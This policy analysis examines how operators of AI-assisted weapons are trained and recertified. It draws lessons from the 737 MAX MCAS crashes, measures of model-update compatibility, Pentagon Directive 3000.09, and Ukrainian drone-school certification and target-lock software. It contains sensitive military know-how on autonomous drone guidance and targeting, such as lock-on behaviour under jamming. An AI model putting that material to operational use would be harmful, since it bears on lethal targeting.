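Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that reported too high an angle of attack. The error made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and it made the airspeed and altitude displays wrong. When the crew retracted the flaps, the error also triggered MCAS, which began to push the nose down. The pilots corrected it and MCAS pushed the nose down again, more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

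An ordinary runaway stabilizer does not set off so many other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how this combination would affect pilots' ability to choose the right procedure. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the column became too heavy to move after just two MCAS activations if the pilot did not counter them.

The same aircraft had a similar failure on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible, but one safe landing does not show that most crews would manage it. The safety board found that the pilots on the previous flight and the two accident flights responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

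Boeing and the FAA responded to the Lion Air crash in stages:

- On 6 November Boeing sent pilots a bulletin to add to their manuals, without mentioning MCAS.
- On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive, also without mentioning it.
- On 10 November, after airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a message that described MCAS.

The FAA did not require simulator training. In January 2019, Boeing was still arguing that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. In February, a senior FAA official told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance.

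On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had described MCAS to airlines in a written notice four months earlier, so this second accident is evidence that a written notice was not enough. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, when every other civil aviation authority had already done so.

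Pilots' actions affected the outcome of the accidents, and Boeing and the FAA both cited them as a factor, but that is a weak defence of the training. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress that a manufacturer selling aircraft worldwide has to make sure that pilots everywhere know how to operate them.

### Return to service and new rules

In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA made the training compulsory in November, when it cleared the aircraft to fly again. Pilots had to practise recovering from a stall with MCAS active, adjusting the stabilizer by hand, and dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading after take-off. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and leaves pilots enough control to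 overcome it.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" new FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA replaced its 2013 guidance on training evaluations in September 2025, partly to carry out the act. The main changes address the mistakes made with the MAX:

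- Manufacturers of airliners should disclose safety-critical information about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.
- They should justify their assumptions about how pilots will respond to failures that have no operating history, and how quickly.
- For aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats, the test pilots include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from US and foreign carriers. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* traces this change to the act.
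- When the board compares a new variant with an older aircraft, the choice of older aircraft should let it consider all the changes made over the life of the design.

If the FAA had followed these rules in 2016, Boeing would have had to explain MCAS and defend the four-second assumption to the people setting the training level. The new test pilots should be more representative than a manufacturer's own. But the guidance itself is not legally binding, so its force depends on the laws and regulations behind it, and the manufacturer still proposes the training level and supplies most of the information.

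A later inspector general report supports changing the rules, not only enforcing them better. According to HSToday, the report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

### Does the precedent apply to learned weapons?

The most important difference between MCAS and a machine-learning detector is that MCAS followed fixed rules. Boeing knew what it had changed in March 2016 and could have explained it on a single page. Engineers who retrain a detector may not know all the new mistakes it makes, so even an honest developer could comply with a disclosure rule and still omit the most important mistake.

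Military crews also have no equivalent of the FAA, and no independent civil agency can ground a weapon after an accident. The armed services buy the weapons, write the courses and certify the crews, so the organisation that wants a weapon quickly also judges whether its operators are ready.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because an independent regulator can still miss a dangerous change and a military customer can get a safer design than airlines do. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it relied on the company for much of its knowledge of MCAS. The Air Force's tanker had the safer version of MCAS.

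The analogy is also weaker because AI software can change much faster than an airliner. Years usually pass between new variants of an airliner, whereas the X-62A team could update its AI and fly it again within hours. A board that needed weeks of test flights for every update could not keep up with changes that frequent.

Despite these differences, part of aviation's method suits learned models well. The board gives the new aircraft to pilots who know only the old one and watches what they do. Testers could do the same with a new detector and operators who know only the old one, and they could learn from the results even if nobody could describe what had changed inside the model. The test would not find every problem, since a MAX with two working sensors might have passed it easily because MCAS would rarely have activated.

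The FAA also failed to pass on information internally, and the Pentagon could do the same. Even if it enforces the June 2026 presidential memorandum's rule on changes by suppliers, a weapons programme office could approve a new detector without telling the instructors.

Anduril and XTEND, like Boeing, have marketed their products as needing less training. The MAX case gives buyers good reason to ask who measured the training requirement, which operators they tested, and whether the seller would lose money if more training were required.

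The lesson about assumed reactions may apply even more strongly to weapons whose safety depends on operators catching false labels. The MAX crews knew something was wrong because the control column was shaking and the nose was dropping, but an operator looking at a bus labelled "missile carrier" may have no warning that the label is false.

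## Recertifying crews when the model changes

In aviation, the level of training crews need is based on a list of what has changed in the aircraft. Engineers who retrain a detector have to test it to find out what has changed, and they may have to do so again a few weeks later. Meanwhile, crews who qualified on the old version keep using the weapon.

### What an update can change

An update can alter more than a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table gives invented examples in which the new release could score better on average but still lead a crew trained on the old one to make mistakes.

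| What engineers change | What the crew had learned | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: they add images of mud and snow | The detector is reliable on dusty roads | It improves in mud and snow but misses some pale vehicles in dust |
| Weights: they retrain on the same images from a new random start | It confuses tankers with missile carriers | It handles tankers better but confuses buses with missile carriers |
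| Labels: they add "rocket launcher" | Crane lorries appear as "truck" | Some crane lorries appear as "rocket launcher" |
| Threshold: they lower it | Nearly every box contains a vehicle | The screen shows more hidden vehicles and more rocks |
| Size: they compress the model for a smaller computer | It finds vehicles two kilometres away | It does well up close but loses distant vehicles |
| Display: they recolour the boxes | Green means a score above 0.9 | Green starts at 0.7 |

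The new display does not change the model, so a test of the model alone would find no difference. Compression can lower accuracy, but a release that combines compression with retraining may still score higher overall.

New labels need particular care. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a classifier is most likely to get wrong what it used to get right when labels are added. The explanation involves the margin, which is the gap in score between the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one. When the margin is small, a slight shift in the boundary between the two labels is enough to change the answer.

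### Counting the errors that are new to a crew

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed an idea from ordinary software, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

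Suppose testers run both versions of a detector on the same 1,000 images.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The new model is correct on 860 of the 900 images that the old model handled correctly, so compatibility is 95.6%. Of the new model's 70 mistakes, 40 are on images that the old model got right.

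Two models' overall accuracy figures don't show how many of the old model's correct answers the new model also gets right. If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and the new one gets 930, the new model could have kept all 900 of the old successes (100%) or lost as many as 70 of them (keeping 92.2%).

Later papers call each of the 40 new errors a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4%. This equals one minus the compatibility score. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give 4.0%, so a buyer comparing two suppliers should check which denominator each one uses.

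A model update can correct more errors than it introduces and still increase the number that the crew misses. Suppose a crew catches 80% of the mistakes it has learned to expect but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. If an update removes 100 familiar mistakes and introduces 50 unfamiliar ones, the crew will miss 20 fewer familiar mistakes but 40 more unfamiliar ones.

| | Model's mistakes | Mistakes that get past the crew |
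|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained crew | 100 | 20 |
| New model, same crew | 30 familiar and 40 new | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| New model, retrained crew | 70 | 14 |

Until the crew retrains, the better model nearly doubles the number of mistakes that get through. To do no worse than before, the crew would have to catch 65% of the new errors without having learned about them. The crew may also keep rejecting some of the 70 labels that are now right.

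An error on a new image may still be of a kind the crew already expects. Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which covers only the cases where the user trusted the model. If the crew already checked every vehicle under trees by eye, and 15 of the 40 errors involve such vehicles, only the other 25 contradict what the crew believes. To use this definition, a service would need to record which labels its crews check and which they accept without checking.

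Both versions weight every error equally. A release that newly mislabels 40 trailers gets the same score as one that newly mislabels 40 buses, so instructors need the images as well as the percentage.

### An experiment with an updated AI

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with the assembly-line game in which a simulated AI called Marvin advises online workers. The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The update took one of three forms:

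- Marvin's errors followed the same pattern as before.
- The pattern became narrower, for example changing from blue squares to small blue squares, so that Marvin made no new errors.
- The pattern changed so that Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right.

Workers did better after the compatible update, but after the incompatible one they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern again.

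The payoffs help to explain this. As before, accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could therefore earn an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the more accurate AI was worth at most 15 cents extra, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single new error.

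The workers' results recovered after a while, but they saw the outcome of each decision immediately after making it. A drone crew that strikes the wrong vehicle five kilometres away may never find out, and so may not learn the model's new pattern of errors. But the workers could not judge the objects for themselves, whereas weapon operators can look at the picture, which should protect them from some of the new errors.

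Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, using two types of model and three datasets, on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The replacement performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. In the worst case, on hospital deaths, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The loss should be smaller for a detector whose first version was trained on far more than 200 images, but the result is good evidence that better overall performance does not by itself ensure that a new model will handle the cases the old one got right.

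### Training a model to keep its old successes

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The usual loss takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (usual loss on cases the old model got right)

Engineers choose λ, which sets how much extra weight training gives to mistakes on images that the old model got right. A λ of zero leaves training unchanged, and a λ of 1 makes such a mistake count twice as much as the same mistake on any other image. When Bansal and colleagues raised λ, compatibility with the old model at first improved with little loss of performance, but very high compatibility required a larger loss. Engineers can probably remove some of the new errors without hurting performance much, and instructors will have to deal with the rest.

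Another method trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. This also copies the old model's mistakes, so one variant imitates it only where it was right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists further approaches, including combining several models and, during training, setting a hard limit on the rate of new errors. It also proposes letting a model withhold an answer, with a threshold set to limit how many of its originally correct answers are lost. A vehicle detector could similarly mark an object as "unknown" instead of guessing.

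Some of these methods have a drawback that matters for weapons. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a method that protects the margins of the old classes but can leave the model worse at recognising new ones. If a service ordered the update because the enemy had a new launcher, that launcher may be the class it cares about most.

Several methods also need the old model or its outputs, which a new supplier may not have. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines a similar situation in search software, where an independently trained component replaces an existing one. It measures which queries get worse results, without modifying the replacement. A service that changes suppliers could make the same comparison on recorded images and give its instructors the cases that got worse.

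It would help if software could warn operators which answers an update had broken, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that reliably identifies them across the tasks it tested. The paper studied language models, so a signal might still exist for a particular detector. Until someone finds one, testers need images whose contents they already know.

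An update can change the explanations that some models give, as well as their labels. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) extends compatibility to these explanations. If a detector highlights the part of the picture behind its decision, an update could keep the label "tank" but highlight the tracks instead of the gun. Operators who had learned to look for a highlighted gun might then reject a correct label.

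### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The modification clauses in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deal with the weapon and its tests.

| Clause | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a | The algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures of an approved autonomous weapon "substantially differ", so that it falls outside its approval | New senior review before formal development and again before fielding |
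| 2.3.h | The design or operating environment changes | The research under secretary coordinates monitoring to identify when the weapon needs more testing |
| 3.b | The weapon uses AI | Tests confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data |
| 3.c | The system changes after initial operational testing | Testers check that critical safety features have not degraded, and identify new operating states |
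| 3.d | The design or operating environment changes | The service that owns the weapon provides for the monitoring |

None of these clauses expressly requires anyone to retrain or retest the crew. The new senior review comes closest, because officials would again have to verify that the training allows human judgement and that operators use it. But the review happens only after a substantial change, and the directive gives no numerical threshold for one. A retrained detector that makes 40 new errors in 1,000 images, while looking for the same targets in the same terrain, might not count as a substantial change.

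Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how a military uses it. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but in practice wait for an operator to approve each engagement. An update that removed the approval step would make such a drone an autonomous weapon, subject to review, but replacing its detector would not, even if operators no longer knew which of the new detector's labels to doubt when approving engagements.

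The tests in clause 3.c could also miss the problem. An operating state is the system's status, such as searching or tracking. A retrained detector could search and track as before, with a working abort button, but mislabel a different set of vehicles. The clause is broad enough for testers to count new errors, but it does not require them to.

The directive arguably already implies a duty to retrain. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, and combatant commanders must use a weapon consistently with that training. If an update changes the capabilities, the old certificate covers training on a system that has since changed. This reading is sensible, but a service could answer that the directive never ties a certificate to a software version. The service could remove the ambiguity by printing the version number on each certificate.

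Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires officials to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There is no matching requirement that instructors be able to retrain crews quickly enough. The Pentagon could add one in the annual reviews that the June 2026 memorandum ordered.

### Updates are faster than courses

The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a guide to one of the Pentagon's routes for buying software, calls for delivery at least once a year. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, goes further by directing the department's organisations to run automated systems that continuously integrate, test and deliver software. Operational testers are to work within those systems and accept validated automated results as evidence, provided the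 results are realistic enough.

The instruction adapts testing to faster updates. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that it also requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while an AI capability is in use. The training Harper describes is for development teams. In the 1,000-image example, a benchmark based on average accuracy would have risen, so monitoring it would not have revealed the 40 new errors.

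The X-62A team could update its AI within hours. By contrast, the Army's planned course for Maven operators lasts eight hours, the draft fires course lasts 24, and MQ-9 crew members normally have 90 days to finish their mission training.

The table shows the hours that each operator would spend per year if every update required the same training.

| Updates | 30-minute test | 8-hour course | 24-hour course |
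|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 32 | 96 |
| Monthly | 6 | 96 | 288 |
| Weekly | 26 | 416 | 1,248 |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so an eight-hour course for every weekly update would take up about a fifth of it. Crews have time for a full course once a year, but a service that updates monthly needs something shorter for most releases.

Existing currency rules don't ensure that crews have practiced with the software version they will operate. If a service updated the MQ-9's tracking software every month, a crew member whose currency lasts 45 or 60 days could still be current based only on practice with a version that had since been replaced.

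### Ways to keep crews up to date

The simplest option is to freeze one version of the model for a whole deployment. Crews get to know its mistakes, and every unit has the same software. But the enemy also has time to learn what it misses, and any dangerous fault remains until the deployment ends.

Batching updates means crews retrain less often but wait longer for corrections. If a service releases updates every 90 days, crews retrain four times a year, and a correction that is ready at a random point in the cycle waits an average of 45 days. Each release also contains more changes, so crews have more to learn at once.

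A written note is much faster. It could show six pictures of vehicles that the detector newly mislabels and six that it now labels correctly, with the check to make for each. The evidence that notes alone work is poor. In the spacecraft experiment, a warning was much less effective than practice, and Boeing's notice about MCAS did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash.

A short test on changed cases gives crews some practice and gives the service evidence of how well they perform. From the 1,000 images, an instructor could take 20 new errors, 20 corrected errors and 20 images that both versions get right. At 30 seconds each, the 60 cases would take half an hour. If a crew catches all 20 new errors, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still about 14%. The test is therefore better at finding crews that need help than at proving the others are excellent.

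Crews could also run both versions for a few weeks. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes methods that keep the old model's predictions and choose between the two answers case by case. A crew's display could simply flag disagreements. In a task with only two possible labels, the versions in the example would disagree on 40 + 70 = 110 of the 1,000 images. Checking those by eye would cover every new error but miss the 30 images that both versions get wrong. A small drone may also lack the computing power for two models.

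The amount of retraining should depend on how much has changed, as it does in aviation. A service could use tiers like these:

| What testing finds | What the crew does | Crew certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change in boxes, labels or display | Reads a short notice | Stays valid |
| New errors, but only where crews already check by eye | Reads a note with pictures and discusses it with an instructor | Stays valid |
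| New errors where crews usually trust the model | Passes a short test on changed cases | Suspended for that version until the crew passes |
| New targets, terrain, sensor or degree of autonomy | Takes a new course and a full crew test | Lapses |

Testers should set the tier by comparing the new release with the version on which the crew last trained. Suppose ten releases in a row each introduce errors on a different 0.5% of the cases that version got right. Each release looks minor compared with the one before it, but by the tenth the crew is using a model that gets 5% of those cases wrong.

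Small changes also take a lot of work to test. If the old model got 900 of 1,000 images right, a new model with 99.5% compatibility would get only four or five of those 900 wrong. Finding 20 such errors would take more than 4,000 images, and someone has to label each one correctly.

### Releasing an update before crews are ready

Recertifying crews takes time, and delaying an update can lead to deaths. Whether to wait depends on how badly the old model performs in current conditions.

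In the earlier example, the old model and its trained crew let 20 mistakes through per 1,000 images. Releasing the new model before the crew retrains would raise this to 38, while releasing it afterward would lower it to 14. The service should keep the old model until the crew has retrained, because fewer mistakes will get through in the meantime.

Now suppose the enemy adopts new camouflage, and the old model's mistakes rise from 100 to 300. The crew still lets through 20 of the 100 familiar mistakes, but it lets through 160 of the 200 new ones, for a total of 180. If the new model still makes only 70 mistakes despite the camouflage, even an unprepared crew would let through 38. Delaying the new model for a month of retraining would then be a serious error.

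A commander cannot treat all mistakes alike, as these totals do. The additional mistakes with the old model may be failures to detect hidden launchers that go on to kill friendly troops, while those with the new model may be false labels on buses. A commander could release the update but require a second type of sensor to confirm any label in the conditions where the new errors occurred. Crews could read the note before their next mission and take the short test within two weeks.

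An emergency release should expire for the same reason an ordinary qualification does. Otherwise, the crew could still be using the new model months later without having practised on any of the cases it gets wrong.

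## Training operators of AI-assisted drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone crews have to keep up with changes in their equipment while they fight. Matlack and Gill (2026) expect a drone produced today to be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months. They interviewed trainers and manufacturers in Ukraine in late 2025 for *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a study for the London School of Economics' foreign policy centre. They found that army centres, volunteer organisations, manufacturers and combat units were all teaching drone operators.

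AI assistance came late to Ukraine's drones. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown since.

### From recruit to first mission

People become drone pilots in several ways. Many take a civilian course before joining the military. Under a two-year trial that began in October 2024, volunteers could also use the state's Diia app to apply for drone jobs in units of their choice, according to the Centre of United Actions' *Cabinet resolution #1170 of October 15, 2024*. The table shows one common route, as Matlack and Gill describe it.

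| Stage | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Basic military training | 51 days (late 2025) | General soldiering, with an introduction to attack and reconnaissance drones and defence against them |
| First drone course at an army centre | 5 weeks (2025) | Quadcopters and reconnaissance drones, then a specialism |
| Course in the unit | 3 to 4 weeks in the 1st Azov Corps (2026) | First-person-view, reconnaissance or long-range strike drones |

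A soldier on this route trains for 107 to 114 days, then shadows a front-line crew before flying missions. The person in charge of shadowing in one organisation considered it the most important stage.

Other courses are shorter, lasting two to six weeks depending on the specialism, the news outlet RBC-Ukraine reported in June 2026 in *Від симулятора до фронту*. Instructors quoted in the article said that a beginner can learn basic flying in a few days. A pilot on a mission also has to deal with weather, terrain, jamming and the movements of friendly and enemy units. Mykola Smetaniuk of Come Back Alive, a charity that supports the army, said commanders want trained people but are unwilling to release a soldier for a month and a half.

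Simulators are the newest part of these courses, and beginners can crash in them at no cost. In August 2026, the free UFDS simulator added two interceptor drones, so operators can practise with them before they receive the real ones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever*).

### How schools are certified

Dozens of private drone schools opened after Russia's full-scale invasion, and at first nobody regulated them. In October 2024 the government began a trial certification scheme. According to Babel's *Private schools of drone operators will be certified in Ukraine*, a school needed at least three drones, three certified instructors and a training programme for certification. Censor.NET's *More than 10 private UAV schools completed certification in October* (2024) explains that schools write their own programmes to meet the defence ministry's requirements.

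Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the rest of the process in *The Ministry of Defence has certified over 30 schools for drone operators*. A commission decides on each application within five days. Schools bring in representatives of military training centres for the practical exam. Graduates who pass receive a certificate and a recommendation for a military specialty. Civilians can obtain the specialty only after joining the military and completing basic training. In December 2025 the schools also gained the right to train operators of ground robots, according to ArmyInform's *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists* (2025).

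A commission can check a school's paperwork in five days but can hardly find out how well its graduates perform. The scheme also gives schools some influence over their own standards. In *Про надання статусу саморегулівної організації та делегування повноважень*, the ministry authorized an association of drone schools to certify instructors and approve training requirements for pilots and crews. Ministry officials can check how the association uses these powers.

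Volunteer organisations can seek a separate "critical status", which exempts their instructors from mobilisation. In return, they have to train a set number of service members. The exemption keeps good instructors teaching, but the quota could discourage schools from failing weak students.

The published totals are hard to compare because they count different things:

- The ministry had certified 33 organisations early in the scheme. For 2025 it reported 34 authorised institutions, 19 of them focused on drones, in *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025*.
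- It also reported that private and state schools trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025.
- Three large volunteer organisations told Matlack and Gill that they had trained more than 250,000 people since 2022. This total covers engineering, navigation and defence against drones as well as flying.
- By October 2026 the manufacturer Vyriy and its partner centres had trained more than 500 soldiers on one reconnaissance drone, according to Militarnyi's *More Than 500 Soldiers Trained to Operate Sokil UAVs* (2026).

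The ministry's 2025 figures do not include how many candidates failed, so they give no pass rate.

The government adopted new certification rules on 4 December 2026, after a two-year trial. The ministry will monitor training quality, and schools will report every quarter, according to TSN's *Кабмін змінив правила підготовки операторів дронів* (2026). These reports would be more useful if they also covered how graduates perform in their units.

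### Target lock is missing from the official skills list

The ministry's list of required skills under the trial, *Вимоги щодо підготовки, перепідготовки, підвищення кваліфікації зовнішніх пілотів та членів екіпажів*, has four levels. Even the lowest, for the smallest drones, covers much of what a light-aircraft pilot learns. Trainees have to read maps, calculate routes by hand, recover from a stall and know what to do if the data link fails.

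The list has no item on automatic target tracking or on the mistakes a learned model makes. Pilots must know the drone's "limitations", and a school could choose to teach the limits of target lock under that heading.

Each level applies to every type of drone in its class, so a pilot can move to a drone with different guidance software without needing a new level. Similarly, an American operator's certificate does not have to specify a software version. The list also sets no minimum number of simulator hours.

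### What the software does for the pilot

A first-person-view drone needs constant manual control, and its video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. Ukrainian forces call software that flies this final stretch "last-mile navigation".

Bondar watched a demonstration of a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot finds a truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes control. One algorithm follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline. With VGI-9, a similar product, the pilot can make small corrections as long as the link works. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target by itself.

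The pilot has already selected the target, so these drones would probably count as semi-autonomous under US policy. Another Ukrainian product, ZIR, also searches for targets. Its model can label infantry, tanks and civilian cars, among other things, and lock on from a kilometre away. In *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian National Guard programmer known as Jack told Euromaidan Press that current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that such drones still generally need an operator to identify the target.

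### What training for target lock should add

A pilot can learn to press the target-lock switch in minutes, but needs more practice to judge when to use it. A lock is likely to be less reliable when the target is small in the picture, partly hidden or similar to its background. Bondar reports that bad weather and fast or camouflaged targets still cause problems. Instructors could show trainees recorded approaches, stop each one before the lock, and ask whether they would lock on, wait or break off.

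As with other tracking software, a lock can also shift to another object when something hides the target. If the lock moves from a military truck to a parked bus, software that only follows shapes or contrast cannot recognise the mistake. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, 2026) describes one example, the guidance on Russia's Molniya drone, which follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it. A model that does classify vehicles might detect that the lock has moved from a truck to a bus, but it could still confuse two similar trucks.

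The pilot may be unable to correct such a mistake. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and locks on from a kilometre away takes 50 seconds to arrive. If jamming cuts the link after 10 seconds, nobody can call off the attack during the remaining 40 seconds. A civilian car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover about 440 metres in that time.

Pilots should treat locking on to a target as the final decision to attack, even though they can sometimes reverse it. Before locking on, they need to check what is around the target and what might arrive before the drone does. They also need to know what the drone will do if it loses the target, since it might fly on or look for another one, depending on the software version. Commanders need the same training because they decide whether crews may use target lock near civilians.

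### Claims about hit rates and training time

The best-known claims about AI assistance come from interviews. None of the sources in the table reports a controlled trial.

| Claim | Source and basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous navigation raises strike success from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS (2025), from several interviewees in military organisations and companies | Some interviewees' companies may benefit from the claim, and crews with the software may differ from those without it |
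| Soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day | CSIS (2025), citing a conversation with a military drone instructor | It covers one function, not the whole job |
| Operators can learn the basics of ZIR in a day | ZIR's developer, in CSIS (2025) | The company is describing its own product |
| Pilot skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success | Matlack and Gill (2026), who heard this estimate often in interviews | Nobody explains how to measure the percentage |

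The improvement in hit rates depends on which pilots are compared. Bondar summarises it as a three- to fourfold increase, but going from the midpoint of the first range (15%) to that of the second (75%) would be a fivefold increase. Front-line operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. A 75% success rate would be less than double the midpoint of that range (40%).

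"Success" is also loosely defined. Bondar explains that the drone is expected to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without hitting a vulnerable part. The figures do not include how often drones strike the wrong object. A claim that crews need only one or two drones per target, instead of eight or nine, adds little independent support because it roughly follows from the higher success rate.

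Still, the software plausibly helps a great deal, since it keeps guiding the drone after jamming cuts the link. To measure the effect, the army could give the module to randomly chosen crews from similar units and count every launch, including those where the crew never learned what the drone hit.

The claim about training time can be true even if courses last weeks, because drone schools teach manual flying as well as autonomous functions, and pilots still have to plan the flight and find the right target. These tasks may also explain why interviewees consider skill so important even when software can fly the last kilometre.

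### How changes reach the crews

Ukrainian forces use at least 200 types of uncrewed platform, and many manufacturers train soldiers on their own products. The best manufacturers run a 24-hour helpline, sort the problems that crews report, and pass them to designers, factories or trainers. One foreign manufacturer requires all its employees in Ukraine to take the five-week drone course alongside recruits.

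Instructors at one army centre spend two or three days a month practising with experienced operators. Others serve with combat units and bring back what they learn. The General Staff fixes about 70–80% of the army centres' curriculum and lets instructors decide the rest. In the Azov corps, commanders update the unit's courses every cycle.

If a drone stays effective for about six months, eight or nine weeks of drone courses take up roughly a third of that time. The software may change sooner. Bondar reports that engineers frequently retrain target-recognition models on new data to cope with decoys and camouflage, but it is unclear how often a typical crew receives a new version.

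When a crew receives a new drone or module, it relies more on the manufacturer's training, an instructor's advice and its commander's judgement than on its original certificate. These methods are quick, but they may leave no record of which version each pilot practised with. Manufacturers have a reason to train crews thoroughly because they want their drones to work well, but like Anduril and XTEND, they also have a commercial reason to present the drones as easy to learn.

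### Russian training

Russian training also varies widely. Bondar's 2026 study for CSIS found that some contract soldiers receive only three weeks of training in total before going to the front. Project Archangel, a volunteer network with centres in about 20 Russian cities, typically runs courses lasting two to three months.

Russia has tried to spread the methods of its best units centrally. In August 2024 it founded Rubicon as both an elite drone unit and a training centre. Rubicon's operators travel to different parts of the front, set up local schools and teach new tactics. Ukraine also uses combat experience in training, but relies more on volunteer organisations and individual units. Russia's state-backed Voin centres teach drone flying to schoolchildren and students, and the centres' instructors learn to use machine-vision guidance. Bondar does not describe how Russian crews learn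 to recognise a bad target lock, so the two countries cannot be compared on this.

### Does combat teach better than certification?

Combat feedback has advantages over peacetime certification. Crews face an enemy that is trying to defeat them, and instructors can add a new form of jamming to a course within weeks. An examiner using last year's syllabus might pass a pilot whose methods no longer work.

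But learning from combat also introduces survivor bias. Army centres recruit highly effective soldiers as instructors, so students hear mostly from people whose methods worked or who were lucky, and not from crews that died using the same methods.

Good teaching also does not reach every unit. Korshak (2026) reports in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* that in June 2026 Ukraine had concentrated its best drone units against Russian supply lines to Crimea. RBC-Ukraine reports that many in the army still distrust the training centres. If each unit retrains recruits in its own way, the quality of their training will depend heavily on which unit they join.

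Combat feedback may be weakest on wrong targets, because target lock is most useful when the link fails, and crews usually lose the video at the same time. Suppose crews make 100 strikes using target lock. In 60 of them, the video lasts until impact and shows three drones hitting the wrong target. In the other 40, jamming cuts the video, and eight drones hit the wrong target. An estimate based on the complete recordings would put the error rate at 5% (3 of 60), but the true rate is 11% (11 of 100). Filming the strikes from a second drone could reveal some of the unrecorded errors.

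Pilots learn more from combat about jamming and tactics than about rare mistakes in choosing targets. Ukraine could keep its fast feedback and add a short test using recorded lock failures, given to new pilots and after software updates.

### What NATO countries have adopted

Allied armies used to train many Ukrainian recruits, but in March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would stop sending recruits abroad, partly because its partners lacked experience of modern warfare. Ukrainians now teach some of their allies. In September 2026 DWAC, a drone warfare course that Ukrainian officers built from combat experience, gained "NATO Selected" status. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Built by Ukrainian officers from real combat* that the course had trained officers from more than ten countries.

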